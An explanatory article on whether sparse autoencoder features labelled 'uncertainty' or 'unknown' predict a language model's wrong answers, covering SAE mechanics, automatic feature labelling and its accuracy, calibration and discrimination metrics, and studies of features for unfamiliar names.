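# Sparse autoencoder features labelled "uncertainty" or "don't know", and whether they predict a language model's errors

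## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean for one to carry a calibration signal?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. For a language model, it takes the list of numbers that the model computes at each word and rewrites it as a sum of a few components, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Some features respond to things a person can name, such as base64 text or the names of chemical elements. Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature, based on passages that activate it. These labels include "uncertainty", "unknown" and "refusal".

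Language models often make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, so a feature that became active before a mistake would be useful. A system could then withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. Whether a feature labelled "uncertainty" becomes active before mistakes, as its label suggests, depends on what it measures. The word "uncertainty" can refer to several things, and one can be present without the others.

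### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its own output back, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

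$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Delta^{(k)}$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $\Delta^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

The residual stream has one vector per token at each layer, so any measurement of it is taken at a particular layer and position in the text. Measuring the same feature at the last word of a question and at the last word of the answer gives two different measurements, and only the first could be used to predict a mistake before the model answers.

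The individual entries of the vector mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect a particular entry to represent "uncertainty". The neurons inside a layer do have fixed axes, but they are also hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

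### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder computes one number per feature from the activation vector $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which zeroes negative values. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a positive threshold learned separately for each feature.

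The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whatever is left:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for fewer active features. In Bricken and colleagues' design, $S$ is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), while in Gemma Scope 2 it is the number of nonzero features (the L0 norm). The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, with between 10 and 150 active at a time.

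An SAE trains on activations alone, and this loss doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right or wrong. Researchers therefore need a separate test, using a set of marked answers, to find out whether a feature is more active before mistakes.

A feature's activation, $f_i(x)$, is a single number at a single token, usually zero. Its decoder direction, $d_i$, is the fixed vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers use activations to predict what a model will do, and add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream to change what it does. Separate encoder weights determine when the feature is active. In Gemma Scope 2, these weights start as a copy of the decoder directions but diverge from them during training, so a feature can respond to one thing and push the model towards something slightly different.

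The units of an activation are a convention, because multiplying $f_i$ by ten and dividing $d_i$ by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rescaling could make an SAE's L1 penalty arbitrarily small, which is why Bricken and colleagues fixed every direction at length one. This rule makes an activation a length in the residual stream, but the typical length of the stream varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. An activation of 30 may therefore be huge at one layer and negligible at another, and it is not a probability of 30%.

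A model also has no single correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding such features to the smaller SAE improved its reconstructions on average, so it had been missing information. They also found that some features could be decomposed into others, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An "uncertainty" feature belongs to one dictionary at one layer, and a dictionary of another size may split it, merge it with something else or lack it.

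### Four things that "uncertainty" can mean

A feature with this label might track any of the following, and each of them can occur without the other three.

| What "uncertainty" refers to | A case in which it occurs alone |
| --- | --- |
| Text about uncertainty | A model continues "The cause of the fire remains under" with "investigation". It gives the word nearly all the probability, and it is right. |
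| Spread of the output distribution | The prompt "Name a European capital" leaves probability on dozens of answers, nearly all of them correct. |
| The chance that the answer is wrong | A small model has picked up a common error and names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with 97% probability. |
| The act of declining to answer | A developer has tuned a model to reply "Pass" to all questions about athletes. It passes on Michael Jordan's sport every time, though it could have named it. |

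Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched an SAE for Gemma 2B IT, a small chat model from Google, for features whose activation differed most between questions the model went on to get right and questions it got wrong. They picked one and then looked at the text that activates it most. The passages included a news report on a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a police statement about a patient whose condition "was not disclosed". These passages are about missing information, but a model may have no difficulty processing them. So the feature's link to errors and its link to this subject matter are separate findings, and neither implies the other.

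Spread is the easiest of the four to measure. For a multiple-choice question with four options, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, take the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$ that the model gives to the options and compute the entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, a model that puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17, and one that spreads its probability evenly has the maximum entropy, 1.39. Entropy is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. The usual remedy is semantic entropy, which involves sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups.

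Spread and error often go together, which makes entropy a useful warning. But Patel and colleagues sorted two models' answers into four groups, by whether they were confident and whether they were right, and found enough answers in each group to run statistical tests. The confident errors include confabulations, which are fluent, assured answers to questions the model has no means of answering. Entropy also differs from the chance of error because it is a property of one output and can be computed from that output alone. A single answer is either right or wrong, so "the chance that it is wrong" makes sense only as a frequency among similar answers.

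Declining to answer is a behaviour that training shapes directly. Ferrando and colleagues use "knowledge refusal" for cases where a model declines because it lacks information, rather than because the request is harmful. They had to leave basketball players out of their error analysis because Gemma 2B IT refused almost every question about them. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had models answer the same trivia questions many times. When a model declined in every sample, its semantic entropy was low because all the samples meant that it did not know, so these refusals were some of its least uncertain outputs by that measure.

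In the same work, Ji and colleagues found that the doubt a model expresses in words is only loosely related to semantic entropy, which measures the spread of its answers. They had a second language model score the doubt expressed in each answer, with refusals at the high end, and correlated the scores with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the correlation was 0.59 on the question set TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA.

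### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A feature would be useful if it were linked to the model's chance of error. There are two standard ways to measure that link, and a score can be perfect by one measure and useless by the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

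$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite sample can check every $p$. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfect ECE is zero. The score depends somewhat on the number of bins. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses 10 and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) uses 25, so small differences between papers mean little. More seriously, a model that gets 84% of questions right has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer 84% confidence, even though that confidence can't help anyone find the mistakes.

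Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Papers that score confidence, such as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), rank right answers above wrong ones instead, which gives the same AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works on raw activations in any units but gives no information about calibration.

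The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses it as the main metric because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Miao and colleagues sum the squared gaps over all the options of a multiple-choice question, so their scores are on a different scale from those given by the formula above.

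A gate is a rule that lets the model answer only when its estimated chance of being right passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of questions the model answers. A stricter threshold usually raises accuracy but lowers coverage, so the two figures need to be reported together. Patel and colleagues built a gate for Llama 3.1 8B on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, using three SAE features chosen by statistical tests on the model's answers, without using the features' labels. With no gate, the model got 62% of the questions right. At a threshold of 0.3, it answered 90% of the questions and got 66% of those right. At 0.7, it answered 43% and got 87% of those right.

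An SAE feature gives an activation rather than a probability. To get the probabilities in such a gate, someone has to fit a mapping from activation to probability on answers already marked right or wrong, then test it on other answers. Guo and colleagues review the common methods. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, $q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$, where $z$ is the raw score and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Histogram binning divides the scores into ranges and gives each range its observed frequency. All three rely on new questions coming from the same distribution as the questions used for fitting.

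### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. A feature fires on 20 of them, and 8 of those answers are wrong. It does not fire on the other 80, and 8 of those answers are also wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature fires | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| Feature silent | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| All answers | 16 | 84 | 100 | 16% |

Histogram binning with two ranges, silent and firing, maps the feature to error probabilities of 10% and 40%. The mapping is perfectly calibrated on this sample, with an ECE of zero, because the probabilities are the observed error frequencies. Its calibration therefore needs to be tested on other answers. The 40% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%.

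The score is modestly able to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Among the 16 × 84 = 1,344 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in 8 × 72 = 576, and the two tie in 8 × 12 + 8 × 72 = 672. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (576 + 336) / 1,344 = 0.68. The Brier score is 0.120, compared with 0.134 for always predicting a 16% chance of error.

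A gate that lets the model answer only when the feature is inactive has a coverage of 80% and raises accuracy on the questions answered from 84% to 90%. It blocks half the errors, but it also blocks 12 right answers per 100 questions. Whether it is worth using depends on how harmful an error is compared with withholding a right answer.

Suppose the same feature is tested on a harder set of questions, where the model gets half of them wrong, and it still fires on half of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. The AUROC stays at 0.68, but the old mapping is no longer calibrated. It still gives a 40% chance of error when the feature fires, although the answer is now wrong 78% of the time.

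### The weak question and the strong question

There are two tests for a feature of this kind. The weaker test is whether it predicts errors at all, meaning that its AUROC on fresh answers is reliably above 0.5. The feature in the example would pass on a large enough sample. The "unknown" feature of Ferrando and colleagues also passes, with an AUROC of 0.73 on their test questions. But with tens of thousands of features to choose from, it is easy to find some that correlate with errors, and the correlations can be weak. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) screened all 24,576 features in an SAE for GPT-2 and found 307 with a significant correlation with correctness. The features most associated with wrong answers responded to hedging and markers of uncertainty, but no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance.

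The strong question is whether the feature adds anything to output confidence, the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, or the entropy of its answer distribution. That signal is already there, and no SAE is needed to get it. Writing $c$ for output confidence and $f$ for the feature's activation, the strong form requires that

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid c, f) \neq P(\text{wrong} \mid c)$$

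For a feature to carry a calibration signal, the answers on which it fires must be wrong either more often or less often than other answers given with the same confidence.

The feature's AUROC of 0.68 cannot settle the strong question, because it would be the same whether or not the model's output already contained the signal. If the model gave a probability of 60% to exactly the 20 answers on which the feature fires, and 90% to the other 80, the output would contain the whole signal and the feature would be a copy of it. If the model instead gave 84% to all 100 answers, its output would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, and the feature would supply all the discrimination.

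It takes a comparison in which the baseline gets a fair chance. The three features that Patel and colleagues used in their gate reached an AUROC of 0.787 for correctness, and output entropy on its own reached 0.805. The features clearly pass the weak test. Setting the two figures side by side still leaves the strong question open, since two signals of equal strength may catch the same errors or different ones. The way to find out is to fit a model on confidence alone, fit another on confidence and the feature together, and compare them on fresh answers. (A copy of output confidence can have some practical use, if it is available partway through the computation and saves the cost of finishing.)

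Ji and colleagues found that adding the doubt an answer expresses in words to semantic entropy raised the AUROC for detecting Llama's false answers from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA, but only from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA. Results for the model's internal activations also vary by task. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that activations predicted which mistakes a model could correct on a second attempt, well beyond what its stated confidence or output probabilities could predict. In tests predicting which physics questions a model would get by a shortcut, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) found that adding activations to other signals raised the AUROC by 0.067, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.137. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer separated right from wrong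 with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the model's calibrated confidence.

Those three studies used full activation vectors. An SAE feature is a single number computed from such a vector, so it can't contain more information about errors than the vector does. A positive result for the full vector doesn't show whether any single feature carries the signal. A negative result is evidence that no feature in the dictionary does, provided the classifier was good enough to find any signal in the vector.

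## How does a feature come to be labelled "uncertainty", and what does the label establish?

Reading a feature's label is much quicker than testing the feature on answers marked right or wrong, so researchers often start from the labels. The model that writes a label usually receives only passages of text and how strongly the feature activated on each token, not the original model's probabilities or whether its answers were correct.

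### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active and showed them to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They marked the active tokens and listed how strongly the feature was active on each. The larger model then wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

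The label depends partly on which passages the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that if it is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to write a concise description that fits those passages but not the ones with weaker activations. If the passages cover the whole range of activation strengths, the description can become too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues also expect that using short passages will cause the labelling model to miss any pattern that depends on a longer stretch of text.

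Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels feature 28,693 from an SAE for layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct "references to uncertainty or estimation in the context of knowledge or processes". GPT-4o mini wrote the label using Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a modified version of a method that OpenAI published in 2023 for labelling single neurons. The feature is active on 0.010% of tokens. Its entry lists "work", "imate" and "Guess" among the tokens that the feature's direction makes more likely. This looks like a feature for the word "guess", as in "guesswork", in which case the label is too broad. A newer Neuronpedia method, *np_max-act-logits*, might have produced a more accurate label, because it gives the labelling model the ten most promoted tokens as well as the text around the strongest activation.

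Similar labels can belong to quite different features. Neuronpedia labels a feature at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B "expressions of uncertainty or doubt". This feature is active on 0.136% of tokens and promotes programming identifiers such as "AddTagHelper", although promoted tokens are weak evidence of what a feature does at such an early layer. Neuronpedia gives a nearly identical label, "expressions of uncertainty or skepticism", to a feature at layer 10 of the older Gemma 2B. That feature is active on 0.640% of tokens, about 4.7 times the rate of the first, though the two rates come from different models and texts. Neuronpedia warns that there are "many times when auto-interp fails to accurately label a feature".

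### What the scores measure

Researchers check a label by giving it to a judge, usually another language model, and testing whether it helps the judge predict the feature's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues describe six ways to score a label like this.

| Score | What the judge does | What earns a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | The predictions correlate with the real activations |
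| Detection | Decides which passages activate the feature | The judge sorts the passages correctly |
| Fuzzing | Decides which passages have the right tokens marked | The judge spots the correct markings |
| Surprisal | Computes how probable a passage is, with and without the label | The label helps more on passages that activate the feature |
| Embedding | Compares a vector for the label with a vector for the passage | Passages that activate the feature are closer to the label |
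| Intervention | Reads text that the model wrote while researchers altered the feature | The text makes the label easier to guess |

Detection and fuzzing can give the same label different scores. Suppose a feature fires on "may" in sentences like "the drug may help", but not in sentences like "you may leave". The label "the word 'may'" would score well on fuzzing, because the judge could find the active token, but worse on detection, because the judge would also accept sentences like "you may leave".

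Every score except intervention tests the label against the feature's recorded activations on pieces of text. None of these scores uses the model's entropy or checks whether its answers are correct. A feature that fires on reports of unsolved crimes could get the label "unresolved or uncertain matters" and a perfect detection score, whether the model found those reports easy or hard to predict. Intervention scoring examines what the model writes, but a feature that made the model write "perhaps" in every sentence would earn a high score for the label "uncertainty" even if the model's answers were as accurate as before.

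A low score doesn't rule out a useful feature either. If a feature tracked the model's own ignorance, the judge would have to work out from the text what the model doesn't know in order to predict when the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues make a similar argument about features that mainly affect output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Searching the labels for "uncertainty" could therefore miss the features that predict errors best.

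The score also depends on the test passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", but on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so a judge who always predicts "inactive" would get everything right, and a label that mentions only Socrates would look perfect. In the paper's own test, the judge ranks three passages, one with low activation, one with medium and one with high. Guessing would get the full order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, judges got it right about 64% of the time, and about 62% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation.

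Sampling passages that activate the feature fixes the Socrates problem, but the inactive passages can still be too easy to tell apart from the active ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested labels on eight models. With random inactive passages, the average AUROC for randomly chosen features was between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the model and the judge. The range fell to 0.64–0.71 when they used inactive passages on which another feature with a similar direction was active. For a feature labelled "uncertainty", random web text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with doubt. A harder test would include passages about disagreement, ignorance or risk.

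### How accurate the labels are

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested how well labels could replace an SAE with 131,000 features, about 50 of which were active at any one token. Llama 3.1 8B was given a 32-token passage and the labels of all the features active at its last token, mixed with the labels of 1,000 inactive ones, and had to judge from each label whether the feature was active. It identified 42% of the active features when the labels were based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths, and 34% when they were based on the strongest activations only. A larger model identified 44%. Adding each label's detection or fuzzing score to the prompt raised the figure to 57–58%. Strongly active features were identified more often than weakly active ones.

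The same labels led to many false positives. The judge correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive features, but in a dictionary of 131,000 features, the other 10% is about 13,000. EleutherAI estimated that if the judge named every feature it rated more likely active than not, it would name about 9,000 per token and find 40% of the truly active ones, so about 20 of the 9,000 would be correct. This is an unusually hard test, because few practical tasks involve picking from the whole dictionary. Still, it means that a passage fitting a label is weak evidence that the feature is active there.

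Labels also predicted activation strength poorly. When the judge rated how strongly an active feature was firing, from 0 to 9, its ratings correlated with the real strengths at only 0.16 to 0.21. An "uncertainty" label is therefore almost no help in choosing the activation threshold that a gate needs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports milder results, using detection and fuzzing on a more balanced set of examples. Labels had an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64, so the judge was usually right when it expected a feature to fire, but it missed over a third of the cases in which the feature did fire. The paper attributes the misses to labels that describe the strongest examples.

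Another way to test a label is to write new text that matches it and see whether the feature responds. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, did this for features of three models, at two layers each. With Neuronpedia's default labels, the success rate ranged from 16% to 38%. Labels that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote did better, at 19% to 56%. He and colleagues were promoting their own labelling method, which reached 27% to 58%, and they picked two failures to illustrate the problem:

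- One feature of Gemma 2 9B had a label about web development and programming instructions. A sentence about buttons in an HTML template gave an activation of zero. A sentence about the programming language Dart gave 135.54.
- GPT-5 had labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person verbs ending in "-s". It stayed silent on a sentence beginning "The analyst checks the figures twice". It responded strongly to a list of made-up film titles containing the word "Hates".

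Both labels are reasonable guesses from a handful of passages, but they are far too broad. The label "uncertainty" would likewise be too broad for a feature that fires only on the word "guess".

People disagree with the automatic scores too. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers examine labels for an SAE with 16,384 features. Each researcher judged about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. The three sessions gave estimates of 45%, 46% and 51% for the share of well-explained features. These estimates are rough because the classifier did badly on the 233 features used to check it. More tellingly, a rule based only on automatic scores classed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern in that set as well explained.

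One feature in that study shows how a label about missing information can mislead. Three labelling models had agreed on the description "missing". A researcher at first found few passages that fitted it, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. In a legal text, that phrase means that the writer has left out a reference, which has nothing to do with what the model knows.

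Most tests of feature labels use English. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. He selected features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. At layer 53, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on a Cyrillic sentence about a Polish skier. Because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian, the gap between those languages and Serbian is probably larger than it would be for typical features. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since he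 used neither to select features.

Delisle and Tan found that the features with the largest effects can differ between SAE training runs, which is a problem for their labels. Some models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These can put nearly all the variance of the residual stream along one direction. Many combinations of features can reconstruct that direction equally well, so each training run learns a different one. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run.

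Delisle and Tan had one language model label the 100 features whose removal did the most damage, and another judge the labels. In GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, the average AUROC for these features was between 0.47 and 0.67, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for random features. The gap was not as large in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. The problem therefore mainly affects anyone who finds an "uncertainty" feature by removing features and seeing which removal has the biggest effect. Patel and colleagues didn't choose features that way, so it gives little reason to doubt their gate.

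None of these figures is specific to features labelled "uncertainty". Abstract labels could turn out better or worse than average.

### From text about uncertainty to wrong answers

An accurate "uncertainty" label establishes only that the feature fires on text about uncertainty. Using the feature to catch errors relies on two further assumptions that need testing: that it therefore fires when the model is unsure, and that it therefore fires when the model is wrong.

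The claim about text needs evidence such as labelling scores, preferably from tests that include difficult passages on which the feature is inactive and new text written to match the label. The claim about the model's state needs a measurement of that state, such as the entropy of the model's answers. A correlation between activation and entropy on ordinary text isn't enough. People tend to hedge about obscure subjects, which a model is also likely to know less about, so a feature that responded only to the word "perhaps" could show the same correlation.

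A better test would separate hedged wording from the model's uncertainty. Researchers could write questions with no hedging, some that the model answers the same way every time and some that it answers differently each time. They could add hedged passages with an obvious next word, like the sentence about the fire that "remains under investigation". A feature that tracks the model's uncertainty should be more active on the questions with varying answers than on those with consistent answers, and should be inactive on the hedged passages.

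Testing whether a feature predicts errors requires answers marked right or wrong, including confident mistakes. Hedged wording is a poor substitute for those marks. In one example from Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for "expressions of uncertainty or conjecture", a model correctly replies that Venus "might actually be the hottest planet". In another, it wrongly replies that "perhaps the New York Giants" won the 1988 Super Bowl. A feature that responded to hedging would fire on both answers. It would also fire too late for a gate that has to act before the model answers.

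It is tempting to think that two fairly strong links add up to a third. They need not. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between a feature and the model's uncertainty, and $r_{BC}$ the correlation between uncertainty and error, the correlation between the feature and error can be as low as

$$r_{AC} = r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}$$

If both links are correlations of 0.7, the correlation between the feature and error could be as low as −0.02, so the feature might have no relation to error at all. If both are 0.5, it could be as low as −0.5. Some measured correlations are weaker than 0.5, including some that Ji and colleagues found between the doubt expressed in a model's words and the spread of its answers.

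A feature can also predict errors when the other claims are false. For example, it might respond to dates and predict errors because the model is bad at dates. It would be useful on questions of that kind but have nothing to do with uncertainty.

### Choosing by label, by contrast or by outcome

How a study chose its features limits what it can conclude. One method is to search a catalogue of feature labels for words such as "uncertainty" and test the matching features. This method is vulnerable to labelling mistakes and misses useful features with unrelated labels. But because the researcher picks the features without looking at the model's answers, a link to errors is less likely to be a chance result of the selection, provided that the researcher reports every feature tested.

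To choose a feature by contrast, researchers write two sets of prompts, such as questions about real towns and questions about invented ones, and look for features that are more active on one set. A feature that separates the sets may be responding to the model's lack of knowledge or just to the odd spelling of the invented names. Researchers can address this by matching the sets on everything else, for example by including real towns with rare names. Even with well-matched sets, the contrast only tests whether the model recognises a town, and a model can recognise a town and still give the wrong population.

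Choosing a feature by outcome means marking the model's answers and looking for features whose activation differs between right and wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues chose their "unknown" feature this way, and Patel and colleagues and *The Confidence Manifold* also selected features by outcome. This is the most direct way to find a feature that predicts errors, but it is likely to select some features by chance. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with no real link to errors, a test at the 5% level would still pick out about 819. The best of them would seem to predict errors well on the answers used to find it, so only new answers can give an unbiased AUROC.

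When researchers select a feature by outcome and then find that its label is "uncertainty", the label is stronger evidence if such labels are rare among the features they rejected. Without that comparison, people can easily take the label as confirmation. For a fair check, researchers could mix the labels of the selected features with those of random features that fire equally often, and see whether a person who doesn't know which are which can pick out the selected ones.

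## Do features for unfamiliar names and for "unknown" predict wrong answers?

Ferrando and colleagues ran two experiments, using different models and measuring features at different points in the text. In one, they looked for features that respond to names unfamiliar to the model. In the other, they looked for features whose activation differs between right and wrong answers, and found the "unknown" feature with an AUROC of 0.73.

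### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

For the first experiment, Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer.

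They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of feature $j$ is the share of unknown names on which it fires minus the share of known names on which it fires:

$$s_j = P(f_j > 0 \mid \text{unknown}) - P(f_j > 0 \mid \text{known})$$

A score of 1 would mean that the feature fires on every unknown name and on no known one. Scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find a feature that worked for every kind of name, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one with the highest minimum score across the four. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The chosen feature, here called the unfamiliar-name feature, fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A search for features that fire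 on known names but not unknown ones gave a familiar-name feature, which fires on the correct versions.

These features were selected by contrasting known and unknown names, without using the features' labels. The contrast depends on the model's own mistakes, because a name counts as unknown only if the model got everything about it wrong.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both features on 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside. The familiar-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.745 for the unfamiliar-name feature. So the absence of a "familiar" signal was a better sign that the model didn't know a name than the presence of an "unfamiliar" one. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the familiar-name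 feature did not fire on 94% of the titles, but the unfamiliar-name feature fired on only 53%. A few of the songs may have been in the training data.

These features might only reflect how predictable the name is, since the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found that activation had a correlation of at most 0.067 with the probability the model had given the token. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because the familiar-name feature fires on only about 0.6% of tokens. If a feature that rare is treated as simply on or off, the correlation would be only about 0.08 even if the tokens on which it fired were a full standard deviation more predictable than average. The result is more convincing for the unfamiliar-name feature, whose correlation in Gemma 2 2B was zero to three decimal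 places.

### Wrong facts about familiar names

Ferrando and colleagues' definition of "known" does little to separate recognising a name from knowing a particular fact about it. They asked the model for six facts about each film, and a film counts as known if the model gets its director and genre right, even if it gets the other four wrong.

The position of the measurement adds a stricter limit. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so its activations at the word "Men" in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" can't depend on the words that follow. The feature has exactly the same activation whether the sentence goes on to ask for the director or the running time. If the model knows one and not the other, the feature can't tell which. (In a question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", the name comes last and the limit doesn't apply.)

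In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) built a similar set of questions about football players instead of basketball players. For 1,865 of the 3,669 names, Gemma 2 2B knew some but not all of the facts. They therefore sorted individual facts instead of names, and took measurements at the end of the prompt, after the model had read both the name and the kind of fact required.

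SAE features separated these groups less cleanly. The best features for known facts had clear separation scores, highest around layers 6 to 14, while the scores for forgotten facts were lower and more variable. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the full activation vector, reached an average AUROC of 0.896 on the same model. So the activations contained information that distinguished the groups, even though no single feature picked out forgotten facts very well.

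However, the groups in this study don't exactly match right and wrong answers. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if most of the relevant tokens in the correct answer ranked in the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if most ranked in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A model could rank the right director 400th, name someone else, and still count as knowing the fact. They left out facts in between, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

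### Raising and lowering the name features

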